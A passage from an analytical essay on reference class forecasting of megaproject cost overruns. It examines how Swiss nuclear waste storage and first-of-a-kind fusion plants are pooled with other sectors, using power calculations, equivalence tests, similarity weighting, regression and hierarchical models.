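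The pooled class had 216 projects for cost and 200 for duration. The P50 and P80 uplifts were 67% and 202% for cost, and 40% and 104% for duration. The resulting budgets were about CHF 14 billion at P50 and CHF 25 billion at P80, compared with the Swiss energy ministry's latest estimate of CHF 12 billion.

The contingency planned at the time was 23%, which would have been enough for only about a quarter of projects if the pooled class is right. The ministry's figure of CHF 12 billion is harder to compare. Both budgets imply a base estimate of roughly CHF 8.3 billion (14 ÷ 1.67, or 25 ÷ 3.02), and the ministry's figure is 44% above that, so it must have contained other allowances or covered more items.

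The 23% is also out of date. The plant owners' next cost study, swissnuclear's *Kostenstudie 2021* (2021), adds separate amounts for imprecise forecasts and for hazards, subtracts an amount for opportunities, and then adds a general safety surcharge. It governs contributions for 2022 to 2026.

### How large a difference the test could miss

With only about 11 stores of each kind, the Swiss tests could have missed large differences. A power calculation gives a rough idea of how large. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

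Overruns are easier to handle here as ratios of actual to estimated cost, on a logarithmic scale. In the pooled class, the P50 ratio is 1.67 and the P80 ratio is 3.02. On a bell curve, the P80 lies 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so the spread is

ln(3.02 ÷ 1.67) ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.70.

The difference between the averages of 11 stores and 194 power plants then has a standard error of

0.70 × √(1/11 + 1/194) ≈ 0.217.

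For the test to have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). That is about 0.61 on the log scale, or a factor of about 1.8.

| Comparison | Smallest factor found with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 11 stores of one kind against 194 power plants | 1.8 |
| 11 stores of one kind against 11 of the other | 2.3 |
| All 22 stores against 194 power plants | 1.6 |

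A typical power plant in the data cost 1.68 times its estimate. If one kind of store typically cost 3.1 times its estimate, the test would still miss the difference one time in five. It would miss the difference just as often if that kind of store typically finished 9% under budget.

These figures are approximate. The formula is for comparing averages of bell-shaped data and assumes the same spread in both groups. The rank test is slightly less powerful on such data, which would raise the 1.8 to nearly 1.9. The most important assumption is the spread of 0.70, which describes only the upper half of the pooled class. Below the median, the spread is about 0.44. Using 0.44 throughout would lower the first two factors in the table to 1.5 and 1.7, so the true values probably lie between these and the table's. Even a factor of 1.5 would allow one kind of store to have a typical overrun of almost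 150%.

Adding more power plants would hardly help, because the small group limits the test. Even with an unlimited number of plants, the first factor would still be 1.8.

The Swiss researchers' mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical studies that investigated or claimed the equivalence of two treatments. In 59 of them, the claim rested only on a test that failed to find a difference.

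Pooling may still have been sensible. A class of 11 stores would have had only two projects above its P80, and the researchers wanted to use as much relevant data as possible. But the tests add little to the case for pooling stores with power plants, which has to rest on similarities between the projects themselves.

### Why the rule gives inconsistent classes

Sorting projects into classes by the Swiss study's p-values also gives inconsistent results. Neither kind of store differs significantly from power plants or from mines deeper than 100 metres, so the stores could share a class with either. But power plants and these mines do differ significantly from each other, so they can't all share one class.

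The result therefore depends on which sectors the analyst pools first. Budzier and colleagues combined the stores with the power plants, then compared that group with the mines. Since 194 of the 216 nuclear projects were power plants, they were mostly comparing power plants with mines. An analyst who started by combining stores with deep mines could have used the same rule to exclude the power plants, and would probably have reached a much lower forecast.

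Sample size helps explain the contradiction. A difference of a given size is easier to detect with 194 power plants than with 11 stores, so the stores may differ from the mines by as much as the power plants do.

Medical statisticians call this procedure test-then-pool and use it to decide whether a new trial can borrow untreated patients from an older one. Viele, Berry and colleagues show that the decision is all or nothing with an example in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*. In the example, 65 of 100 patients in the old control group responded, and the new control group has 200 patients. A test at the 10% level lets the researchers borrow all 100 old patients if 109 of the new ones respond, but none if 108 do.

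Analysts can also choose the significance level, and a higher level makes pooling harder. With the same data, raising the level from 5% to 20% would make the kind of store with a p-value of 0.131 differ significantly from the mines, so only the kind with a p-value of 0.340 could still be pooled with them.

The rule might even allow a class to combine projects that specialists deliberately keep separate. In *An Ex-Ante Method to Verify Commercial U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Decommissioning Cost*, Lordan-Perret, Bärenbold and colleagues (2022) argue that projects don't belong in one class simply because they are all nuclear. To forecast the cost of removing radioactive material from closed American reactors, they used only commercial plants that had already done this under the same regulator, which left nine. The median overrun was 19%, far below the 68% for new power plants in the Swiss data.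 Part of the gap comes from the baselines, since most of the nine estimates date from after work had begun. With a spread of 0.70, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors and would need to be nearly 2 to be significant, so a forecaster who followed the Swiss rule could well have pooled dismantling with construction.

### Who sets the pooled forecast

Power plants make up 90% of the Swiss cost class and largely determine its forecast. The plants alone have a median overrun of 68%, and adding 22 stores changed the median to 67%.

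The stores have just as little influence on the upper end. Suppose half of them overran by more than the power plants' P80, instead of the expected fifth. The share of projects above that level in the combined class would rise only from 20% to 23%. The pooled P80 would rise slightly, while a P80 for stores alone would be far higher.

The forecast for waste storage is therefore, in effect, a forecast for power plants. It may be the best available, but describing it as based on 216 comparable projects makes it sound more certain than it is. If a forecaster thinks the 22 stores are more relevant than the plants, the stores should have more weight. A simple check is to give each group half the total weight and see how far the P50 and P80 move.

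### Testing for similarity

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that two sectors differ by at least a stated margin. It allows pooling only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* (Wied, Posch and Hilgers, 2024) describes a medical trial design based on such a test. If the old and new control groups pass the test, the researchers combine them. Otherwise they leave out the old patients and recruit more new ones.

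The forecaster should set the margin before looking at the overruns, based on how large an error the budget can absorb. In the Swiss case, a margin of 1.25 allows the typical cost ratios of stores and power plants to differ by up to a quarter, which is an error of about CHF 3.5 billion on a P50 budget of CHF 14 billion.

In a common version of the test, the analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. With 11 stores and 194 power plants, the interval extends by a factor of about 1.4 in each direction, so the two groups could not pass with a margin of 1.25 even if they had the same average. The following table, which again uses the spread of 0.70, shows how many projects would give an 80% chance of passing if the two sectors were truly identical.

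| Margin | Stores needed against 194 power plants | Projects needed in each of two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 150 | 170 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 52 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |

Far fewer than 150 finished waste stores worldwide have usable records. Wied and colleagues warn that in medicine, too, a small margin can leave the test with too little power. A forecaster also can't add more projects when the test fails. In practice, a test on a small sector has to use a wide margin. With a margin of 2, two sectors can pass even if one's typical cost ratio is almost double the other's.

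The equivalence test needs project-level overruns, measured from the same kind of baseline in both sectors. If the sectors fail the test, the data can't justify pooling them, so any decision to pool rests on judgement and the forecast should be wider.

### Comparing the upper tails

Two sectors can have similar medians and very different risks of an extreme overrun. The rank test is poor at detecting this difference, because a store that overran by 900% would have the same rank if it had overrun by 300%, as long as no other project lies between those two figures. Budzier and colleagues described the nuclear projects as similar only up to an overrun of 300%.

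The average overruns in Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, 238% for nuclear waste storage and 120% for nuclear power, suggest that the upper tails do differ. If the medians are as close as the Swiss study found, waste storage must have more extreme overruns to produce an average that high. The book's sample may differ from the Swiss one, and a few projects could account for most of the gap, but a P80 or P90 for waste storage depends on those same projects.

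One way to include the tails is to compare whole distributions. Yang, Liu and Evans (2026), in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, do this with the maximum mean discrepancy. Roughly, it compares how closely outcomes resemble others in their own group with how closely they resemble those in the other group. With a suitable measure of resemblance, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Their test permits pooling only if the data show that the discrepancy is below a stated limit. This is better than comparing averages, but the limit is harder to set because a discrepancy of 0.1 has no obvious equivalent in money.

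For a budget, a simpler test is to count how many stores exceeded the power plants' P80. If the two sectors have the same risk, about four of the 22 stores should exceed it. Even if stores were twice as likely as power plants to exceed it, so that about nine were expected to, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference only 55% of the time.

The sample may contain no examples of more extreme overruns. With 22 stores, there is a one-in-three chance that none comes from the worst 5%. Lordan-Perret and colleagues use Wilks' formula, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, to calculate how much confidence a small sample supports. The probability that the largest of n overruns lies above the true P80 is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The largest overrun among their nine closed reactors was 124%, so they can be 87% confident that at least 80% of such projects will stay below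 that figure. They would need about 58 reactors to be 95% confident about 95% of projects.

### Leaving one sector out

A more direct check is to pretend that one source sector has no record, forecast it from the others, and see how far off the forecast is. This imitates the position of someone forecasting a new technology.

Forecasters already run a similar test on single projects. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, removed each of 18 roads in turn and calculated uplifts from the other 17. The P50 uplift would have been enough for nine roads, and the P80 uplift for 14. The researchers took this as evidence that their class was robust.

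The result was almost guaranteed, because any 18 different numbers would have done just as well. If you remove one of the 18 overruns, the median of the rest is always above it if it came from the lower nine and below it if it came from the upper nine. The P50 must therefore succeed exactly nine times. The P80, as the researchers calculated it, must succeed 13 or 14 times.

Leaving out a whole sector avoids this problem, because the other sectors' overruns don't have to resemble those of the missing one. Budzier's published figures for seven project types are enough for a simple version of this test. For each type, the forecast is the average share of projects in the other six types that overran by more than 85%.

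| Sector left out | Forecast share above 85% | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 24% | 0% |
| Roads | 24% | 2% |
| Rail | 22% | 10% |
| IT | 22% | 13% |
| Buildings | 21% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 17% | 43% |
| Olympic Games | 14% | 57% |

The forecasts are all between 14% and 24%, while the actual shares range from 0% to 57%. Only the forecast for buildings is close. Someone using the other six records to forecast the first nuclear plants would have put the risk of a very large overrun at about one in six, but the actual share was more than two in five.

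This is a harsh test, since no sensible forecaster would give solar farms and the Olympic Games equal weight in a nuclear forecast. Using more similar sectors might work much better, provided the forecaster chooses them by a rule written down before seeing the results. The same rule should select the sources for every sector left out, or the forecaster will be tempted to find a good match for each one afterwards.

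The check needs several sectors with project-level data and matching baselines. Its sample size is the number of sectors, so a class of 250 projects from four sectors provides only four tests, and the four forecasts share much of their data. Four tests are too few to confirm that an 80% forecast is right 80% of the time, but enough to expose a bad one. The typical size of the forecast errors can also help model how much sectors differ.

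Cost overruns can differ between places even within one sector. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the Hong Kong roads with 863 roads from 34 countries. The average overruns, 11% in Hong Kong and 20% elsewhere, did not differ significantly, but the share of roads that went over budget did, at seven in ten in Hong Kong and nine in ten elsewhere (p = 0.006). So it's worth checking the frequency of overruns and the upper tail, as well as the average, before borrowing a class.

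### When the target sector has no projects

The Swiss researchers had 22 stores to compare with power plants, but the same test can't be done for fusion because there are no fusion power plants to compare with projects in another sector.

Experiments can fill in a little of the missing record. NCSX, an American fusion experiment, had overrun its first baseline by 86% when the government cancelled it. That is slightly above the median for the nuclear power plants, 43% of which overran by more than 85%, and much further above the median of 35% for the 132 space missions, most of them NASA's. This mildly favours giving fission more weight than space, but NCSX is only one project, and its final overrun would probably have been higher. A forecaster should also include fusion experiments that went well, if their estimates survive.

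Without better evidence, it is more honest to calculate a separate forecast from each source sector before combining any. For a fusion plant with a base estimate of £5 billion, the median overrun of the space missions gives a P50 budget of £6.8 billion. The median for pressurised water reactors gives £7.4 billion, and the median for boiling water reactors gives £11 billion. A single pooled P50 would hide the gap of more than £4 billion between the lowest and highest budgets. The three budgets are not strictly comparable, because the space overruns are measured from an earlier stage of design than the reactor overruns.

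## Adjusting the forecast for how the project differs from its class

The separate budgets for a £5 billion fusion plant, which ran from £6.8 billion to £11 billion, were all calculated as if the plant were typical of a borrowed class. Its planners will usually think it differs, and they may have an unusually experienced contractor or an untested blanket. A forecaster can quantify such differences by moving the planners' estimate part of the way toward the class average, giving similar projects more weight, calculating the overrun from measurable features of the project, or forecasting each part of the plant separately.

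### Moving an estimate toward the class average

In *Delusion and Deception*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues add two steps to the usual three. Once the forecaster has placed the new project in the class by intuition, the fourth step is to judge how reliable such placings are, and the fifth is to pull the placing back toward the class average:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average).

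Here r is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and the actual outcomes. The forecast equals the class average if r is 0 and the planners' own estimate if r is 1. In the article's example, planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, railways in the class cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6, so the forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion.

This probably isn't enough, because the formula suits estimates that are too extreme but right on average, and planners' estimates are usually too low on average. Suppose the railways in the class were estimated to cost an average of $4.7 billion but actually cost an average of $7 billion. The new project's $4 billion estimate is only $0.7 billion below the average estimate. If estimates and outcomes vary equally, the forecast should be 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 4.7), or about $6.6 billion.

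A high correlation between estimated and actual costs does not prevent this problem. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 dams. Their estimated and actual costs had a correlation of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, yet the dams cost 96% more than estimated on average. The correlation is high mainly because big dams had both higher estimates and higher actual costs than small ones. A forecaster who used 0.93 as r would hardly correct the estimate.

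When the class mixes different kinds of project, the formula works better on overruns than on costs, because there is no reason to move a fusion plant's estimated cost toward the average cost of railways and space probes. Suppose the class overran by 120% on average, as fission reactors did, and the planners of a £5 billion fusion plant argue that theirs will overrun by only 20%.

| r | Forecast overrun | Forecast cost |
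|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120% | £11.0bn |
| 0.3 | 90% | £9.5bn |
| 0.6 | 60% | £8.0bn |
| 0.9 | 30% | £6.5bn |

Each 0.1 increase in r lowers the forecast by £0.5 billion, but nobody can measure r for fusion plants because there are no outcomes to compare with planners' predictions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest calculating correlations for other kinds of work, such as roads and bridges, and judging where the new kind belongs on that scale. But unlike road planners, fusion planners have had no chance to learn from experience which of their projects are risky.

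Even a team with a record may not know its r very well. If ten past predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.9. For a first fusion plant, the safest value is zero, which leaves the class average unchanged. (The result is an average, not a P50 budget.)

### Weighting past projects by similarity

Similarity weighting changes the reference class itself. Raters score how similar each past project is to the new one, and the forecaster weights each project by its score.

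| Overrun | Similarity score (0 to 10) | Running total of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 6 | 14 |
| 200% | 8 | 22 |

Without weights, the P50 uplift is 50%, the middle overrun. With weights, it is 90%, the overrun at which the running total of the weights passes 11, half their sum of 22. If the raters had given the last project a 1 instead of an 8, the P50 uplift would have stayed at 50%.

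The most encouraging evidence for this approach comes from film. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) forecast film revenues better than regression models did, using a method they call similarity-based forecasting. As Lovallo describes in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, raters saw a poster and a line or two about each new film, and judged how similar it was to 40 earlier films that shared its genre, actors or story line. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual variables, such as the film's budget, the average error was 25%.

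A studio head told Lovallo that the studio's own forecasts were off by 100% on average. That figure is doubtful, because his example was a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million, a 50% error.

The 2012 paper also covers private-equity investments, where using a whole class of similar cases gave better results than using a few cases familiar to the decision-maker. But investors and studios have many finished cases they can use to check whether similarity ratings predict outcomes. In 2009, Flyvbjerg and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that similarity-based forecasting works for infrastructure. For fusion, raters have no outcomes they can use to check whether a fission plant or a space telescope is the better match.

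Another experiment raises doubts about the weights. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, sent experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover and a nurses' pay dispute. Some experts picked the outcome they expected from a list. Others described similar cases they knew, scored each for similarity and noted which outcome on the list each one pointed to. The researchers took the outcome of the highest-scoring case as the forecast.

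These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who simply picked an outcome and 28% for chance. Forecasts by experts who knew at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though there were only 23 such forecasts. Years of experience in conflict management made no useful difference.

Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all the cases an expert had listed. Three of them weighted the cases by similarity score, and all four were right only 39% or 40% of the time. Using just the closest case worked better, which seems to conflict with Lovallo's finding that using many cases works better than using a few.

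The gap could be due to chance, since there were only 97 forecasts about eight conflicts. Picking one of a few possible outcomes is also not much like estimating a percentage. An uplift taken from the single most similar project would depend on whether that project had been lucky. The experiment's best lesson for cost forecasters is probably that it helps to make experts write down several comparable cases before they predict. An earlier experiment that the paper cites also supports this. Among 123 people who estimated how long a computer assignment would take them, those who first thought of similar situations were less optimistic.

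In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) asked 76 project managers which properties make two projects similar, then tested the answers on 52 real projects. A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, gives preliminary results for the six properties that the managers ranked highest. Forecasts improved, up to a point, as the researchers used more of these properties to sort projects into classes.

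| Properties used | Gain in accuracy, duration (percentage points) | Gain in accuracy, cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

The gains are small, and with only 52 projects, the peak at five properties could easily be due to chance. Servranckx and colleagues point out that each extra property also makes the classes smaller and the results less reliable. Five properties with only two possible values each would divide the 52 projects among 32 possible classes, an average of fewer than two projects per class.

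Weighting projects also makes the class less informative, though this is easier to overlook. If ten projects in a class of 100 each count ten times as much as any other, the class is about as informative as 33 equally weighted projects. A forecaster who uses weights should therefore report this effective size and show how far the P50 and P80 move when a second group of raters scores the projects.

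### Predicting the overrun from the project's features

Regression uses measured features of projects instead of opinions about how similar they are. Analysts fit a formula that relates features known before construction to the overruns of finished projects, then enter the new project's values.

The classic example is RAND's *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). Using confidential records from 34 oil, chemical and mineral companies, it found that three things explained most of the error in the estimates: how much of the technology was new, how completely the project had been defined, and how complex the plant was.

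Two years later, RAND published instructions for using the equations on other first-of-a-kind process plants. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains where to find each input and how to interpret it, with one facility as a running example. Two forecasters who follow written instructions are more likely to enter the same values than two who each rate a plant's novelty out of ten.

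The RAND approach is useful to a fusion forecaster because it separates the effects of new technology from those of vague early designs, which an average overrun combines. A plant's owner can't make it less novel before the budget is set, but can pay for more design work and then make a new estimate.

A sample of 44 plants can support only a few variables. A fusion plant may also contain a larger share of unproven technology than any of the 44 did, in which case the formula would extrapolate beyond the range of observed plants.

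The dam study went further and used its formula to forecast a real project. Ansar and colleagues analysed dams from 65 countries with a multilevel model, which allows for dams in the same country having similar outcomes. They started with 36 possible explanatory variables and kept two, the planned construction time and the country's long-term inflation rate. Each extra year of planned construction was associated with a cost overrun about 5% to 6% higher.

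Such a model can reveal misleading comparisons. North American dams overran by 11% on average, and dams elsewhere by 104%, but the regional differences were no longer significant after controlling for other features of the projects. The gap in averages therefore doesn't by itself justify treating North America as a separate class.

The researchers then forecast the cost of Diamer-Bhasha, a dam in Pakistan estimated at 894 billion rupees and scheduled to take ten years. With long-term inflation of about 8%, the model predicted a 44% overrun, for a cost of about 1,288 billion rupees. For a similar dam in the United States, it predicted a 16% overrun. The unadjusted class gave the same uplifts for both dams, 26% at P50 and 99% at P80.

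The paper reports 44% as the expected (average) overrun, but the true average is probably higher because of how the researchers handled extreme values. To reduce their influence, they fitted the model to estimated cost divided by actual cost, then inverted the prediction. Suppose one dam costs exactly its estimate and another costs four times as much as estimated. Their average ratio of actual to estimated cost is 2.5. The average of the inverted ratios is 0.625, and inverting that gives only 1.6.

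The choice of variables is another weak point. If an analyst tests 36 irrelevant variables at the 5% level, nearly two will look significant by chance on average, and the two in this model had p-values of about 0.02. Planned duration is at least a plausible cause, because a longer schedule leaves more time for prices and plans to change. A forecaster should still want to see the formula work on dams the researchers didn't use to build it.

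Ansar and colleagues warn readers not to apply their results to nuclear power, or even to smaller dams. For example, their formula gives an overrun of roughly 16% for a ten-year fusion project in a country with American inflation, whereas the median overrun for pressurised water reactors is 47%. The formula has no term for new technology, and a forecaster can't estimate one from data on dams.

Some evidence suggests that the causes of error carry over between sectors better than the formulas do. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, found the same main factors across several types of system: how well planners had defined the system at the time of the estimate, later changes to it, and how innovative it was. We can therefore reasonably assume that an undefined design and untried technology will also raise a fusion plant's overrun, but we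 can't infer by how much.

An analyst can borrow the size of an effect from another industry only if both industries measure the variable in the same way and from the same baseline, and the new project lies within the range of the original data. The formula should also be tested outside its own industry, for example by fitting it to process plants and checking how well it predicts the overruns of fission plants and space missions. Until a formula passes such a test, fusion forecasters can best use it as a reason to choose an uplift from the upper part of the class, while stating openly that the exact amount is a judgement.

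### Forecasting the plant part by part

Large parts of a fusion plant, such as the offices and turbine hall, will be ordinary, and builders have put up thousands of them. A forecaster can therefore split the estimate, using ordinary reference classes for these parts and keeping the wide ranges for the magnets and the blanket.

The dam data give this idea some support. Dams with longer walls had longer delays, while those with more generating capacity had shorter ones. Ansar and colleagues conjecture that this is because builders construct each wall on site to suit the ground, whereas factories make turbines as identical units. Iceland's Kárahnjúkar plant, for instance, has six units of 115 megawatts each. For fusion, this explanation needs a qualification. Turbines are predictable because their makers have built them before, and the coils of the NCSX experiment cost far more than estimated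 even though they were manufactured components too.

Usable figures exist for the ordinary parts. Ansar and colleagues list an average overrun of 6% for thermal power plants, and P80 uplifts of up to 44% for standard civil engineering and up to 66% for non-standard work. For the magnets and the blanket, we have only scattered cases such as NCSX. We can use these to judge roughly how wide a range should be, but not to set a P80.

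Woodruff and colleagues use a version of this approach in their costing software for fusion plants. They multiply the base cost of each part by three uncertain factors, for the price of materials, the maturity of the technology and the savings from repeated production. The maturity factor depends on the part's technology readiness level, which runs from early concept to commercial product. The lower the level, the wider the range from which the software draws the factor. The software repeats the draws many times, adding up the cost of the parts each time, to produce a range of costs for the whole plant.

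The centre of a readiness adjustment's range matters as much as its width. Suppose the adjustment factor has a median of 1 for both an untested blanket and a standard turbine, with a spread on a logarithmic scale of 0.7 for the blanket and 0.2 for the turbine. The P80 is then 80% above the original estimate for the blanket and 18% above it for the turbine. But the P50 equals the original estimate for both, so the adjustment does not correct any optimism in those estimates.

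Setting the average of each factor to 1 instead gives a worse result. The blanket's median factor falls to 0.78, which puts its P50 budget 22% below the estimate purely because nobody has built a blanket. Readiness levels can therefore help set the width of a range, but its centre has to come from the overruns of real projects.

Adding up the parts can also understate the uncertainty in the total cost if the forecast assumes that the parts vary independently. For a plant with ten equally expensive parts, each with a standard deviation of 40% of its cost, the standard deviation of the total is only 13% if the parts are independent, because high and low costs largely cancel out. It is 24% if each pair of parts has a correlation of just 0.3. Some correlation is almost certain in a fusion plant, since the same organisation estimates all the parts and a late magnet delays everything that has to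 be installed after it.

Some costs don't belong to any part, such as the site supervision that helped drive up the cost of American reactors, or the assembly work missing from NCSX's original risk plan. Woodruff and colleagues conclude from ITER, NCSX and similar facilities that first-of-a-kind fusion programmes are especially prone to optimism about manufacturing, regulation and integration (making the parts work together).

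Forecasting each of a fusion plant's systems separately makes it easy to miss the cost of getting them to work together. Ten systems have 45 possible pairwise interactions, and testing a magnet on its own shows little about how it will behave next to a hot blanket. The cost records of turbines in gas plants also won't include a year of waiting for the rest of a fusion plant to work.

A forecaster who works part by part should therefore treat assembly and commissioning as a separate part with its own wide range. Comparing the total with a forecast based on whole projects also helps, because those projects' overruns already include the cost of parts that didn't fit together. If the total is much lower than that forecast, the most likely explanation is that the list of parts is incomplete.

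### Evidence for an adjustment

Planners can use any of these methods to bring back the optimism that the reference class was meant to remove. They can argue for a higher r, a lower similarity score for the project that went badly, or a more generous readiness level. Each request may sound reasonable, but together they can remove much of the uplift. If a class has an uplift of 100% and the planners win five adjustments that each reduce the remaining uplift by 15%, the final uplift is 44%.

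Experts who depart from their own comparisons don't have a good record. In the conflict experiment, after the experts had scored their similar cases, Green and Armstrong also asked them for personal forecasts. In 22 instances, the personal forecast contradicted the expert's own cases. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45%. The sample is small, but it supports choosing a rule in advance and keeping to it.

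Lovallo similarly advises in the McKinsey interview that everyone involved, including the most senior decision-maker, should agree on the reference cases before anyone sees the result. The same should apply to r, the similarity scores and the readiness levels. Some people won't want this procedure. The studio head turned down Lovallo's offer of a free trial, saying he didn't want evidence to exist that he should have chosen different films.

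A sensible rule is to reduce the uplift only on evidence that someone with no stake in the project could check. A team's complete record of past estimates and final costs would qualify. A year-long test of a full-size blanket module in realistic conditions would also qualify, but only for reducing the uplift on the blanket's share of the budget. An experienced team, a detailed risk register and a promise to learn from ITER would not qualify, because many projects that overran badly had similar advantages.

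Upward adjustments also need evidence, though perhaps less of it, because past forecasts have mostly been too low. The main risk is counting the same effect twice. If the forecaster chose the class because its projects were novel, their overruns already include the usual effect of new technology. A further allowance for an untested blanket is then justified only if the plant is more novel than those projects. The forecaster should publish the unadjusted forecast next to the final one, with the size of each adjustment and the evidence for it.

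## Widening the forecast for differences between sectors

Planners can adjust a forecast only for differences they know about. Fusion may also have its own typical overrun, as railways and reactors do, for reasons nobody has seen yet. A hierarchical model widens the forecast to allow for this by treating a fusion plant as the first project of a new sector, whereas simply pooling past projects treats it as one more project from the source sectors.

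### Two steps of chance

In a hierarchical model, chance enters twice. Each sector first gets its own typical overrun, drawn from a wide distribution that covers all sectors. Each project then lands above or below what is typical for its sector. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, writes the basic version in two lines, which for overruns become:

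log(actual ÷ estimated cost) = overall centre + sector's deviation + project's deviation,

where the sector deviations have a standard deviation of t and the project deviations a standard deviation of s. On the log scale, a project that costs twice its estimate lies as far above the estimate as one that costs half lies below it.

Medical statisticians use such models to predict how well a treatment will work in a new group of patients. The method of Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, carries over to a new sector. With k source sectors whose typical overruns are known about equally well, the variance of the forecast for one new project is roughly

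s² + t² + t²/k.

The first term covers chance variation in the individual project, and the second covers the unknown typical overrun of the new sector. The third covers the error in the overall centre, which is an average of only k sectors. Adding projects from the old sectors improves the estimate of s but doesn't shrink any of the three terms, and adding more sectors shrinks only the third.

### Partial pooling

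The same model also improves the estimates for the old sectors. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting such models, illustrates this with baseball. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 attempts in the 1970 season, and Max Alvis in 16%. Complete pooling would give all 18 players in the data the same estimated ability, about 27%, while no pooling would use each player's own figure. Partial pooling moves each figure part of the way toward the average, because the best early scores probably include some good luck and the worst some bad luck. Over the rest of the season, Clemente's figure was 35% and Alvis's was 20%.

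How far a sector's figure moves depends on how noisy it is:

share of the distance moved = sampling variance ÷ (sampling variance + t²).

Every sector's estimate moves all the way to the average if t is zero, which is complete pooling, and none of them moves if t is very large.

The Swiss study of nuclear waste storage provides five groups that can stand in for sectors. The next table uses t = 0.22 and s = 0.70.

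| Group | Projects | Observed median overrun | Share of the distance moved | Partially pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | 194 | 68% | 8% | 66% |
| Low and intermediate-level waste stores | 11 | 73% | 59% | 53% |
| High-level waste stores | 11 | 40% | 59% | 40% |
| Mines deeper than 100 m | 11 | 33% | 59% | 37% |
| Mines deeper than 300 m | 20 | 0% | 45% | 16% |

The power plants hardly move, because 194 projects fix their median well. The 11 low-level stores lose more than a quarter of their overrun.

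Research on project overruns has mostly either used records from other groups of projects in full or excluded them. *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (2013) found that overruns differ between roads, railways, tunnels and bridges, and concluded that each type needs separate analysis. For railways, it advised using only projects from the same part of the world. This avoids misleading comparisons but discards any useful information in the other records. The dam model by Ansar and colleagues is a rare exception, though it groups projects by country rather than by sector.

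### The five groups as sectors

Suppose a new technology had only these five groups to borrow from. Their median ratios of actual to estimated cost are 1.68, 1.73, 1.40, 1.33 and 1.00. The logarithms of these have an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, which serves as a first estimate of t. Within a sector, s is about 0.70, from the upper half of the nuclear pool. The forecast variance is then

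0.70² + 0.22² + 0.22²/5 ≈ 0.55,

so the standard deviation is about 0.74. The P50 ratio is e^0.34, or 1.40, and the P80 lies 0.84 standard deviations higher on the log scale, at about 2.62.

| Forecast | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 216 nuclear projects, as published | 67% | 202% |
| All 247 projects in one pool | about 59% | about 190% |
| Five groups with equal weight, t = 0 | 40% | 154% |
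| Five groups with equal weight, t = 0.22 | 40% | 162% |

(The second row assumes a spread of 0.70 in every group.)

The P80 fell by 40 points because the method changed the weights, which lowered the centre of the forecast. Power plants make up 90% of the nuclear pool but are only one of five groups here, and the deepest mines, with a typical overrun of zero, now count as much as the power plants do. The widening itself raised the P80, but only from 154% to 162%. Variances add, and t² is about 0.05 against 0.49 for s², so the total spread grows by only 6%.

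The lower P80 therefore does not justify a smaller budget, because it assumes that the new technology is as likely to resemble a deep mine as a reactor. It also does not replace the Swiss forecast. Waste storage is not a new sector and has 22 finished projects, so the partially pooled medians for stores are a better basis for that forecast.

### How the shares of the sectors change a pool

A plain pool weights each sector by its number of surviving records, regardless of its relevance. For example, a pool might combine power plants, with a median overrun of 68%, and deep mines, with a median of 0%, each with an assumed spread of 0.70.

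| Power plants : mines | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 60% | 193% |
| 50 : 50 | 30% | 144% |
| 10 : 90 | 5% | 93% |

The P80 halves across the rows, although nothing about either sector changes. A forecaster who found a large new archive of mining projects would lower the forecast for a fusion plant without having learned anything about fusion.

In a hierarchical model, extra records stop adding to a sector's weight once its typical overrun is well established. Power plants make up 79% of the 247 projects but get only 34% of the weight if the model weights each group by how precisely its median is known. The P50 is then 42% instead of 40%.

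Forecasters can get most of this benefit without a statistical model by giving every sector the same total weight in the pool. The variance of an equally weighted pool is only about 2t²/k smaller than the model's. With the five Swiss groups, the P80 would be about 159%, compared with 162% from the model.

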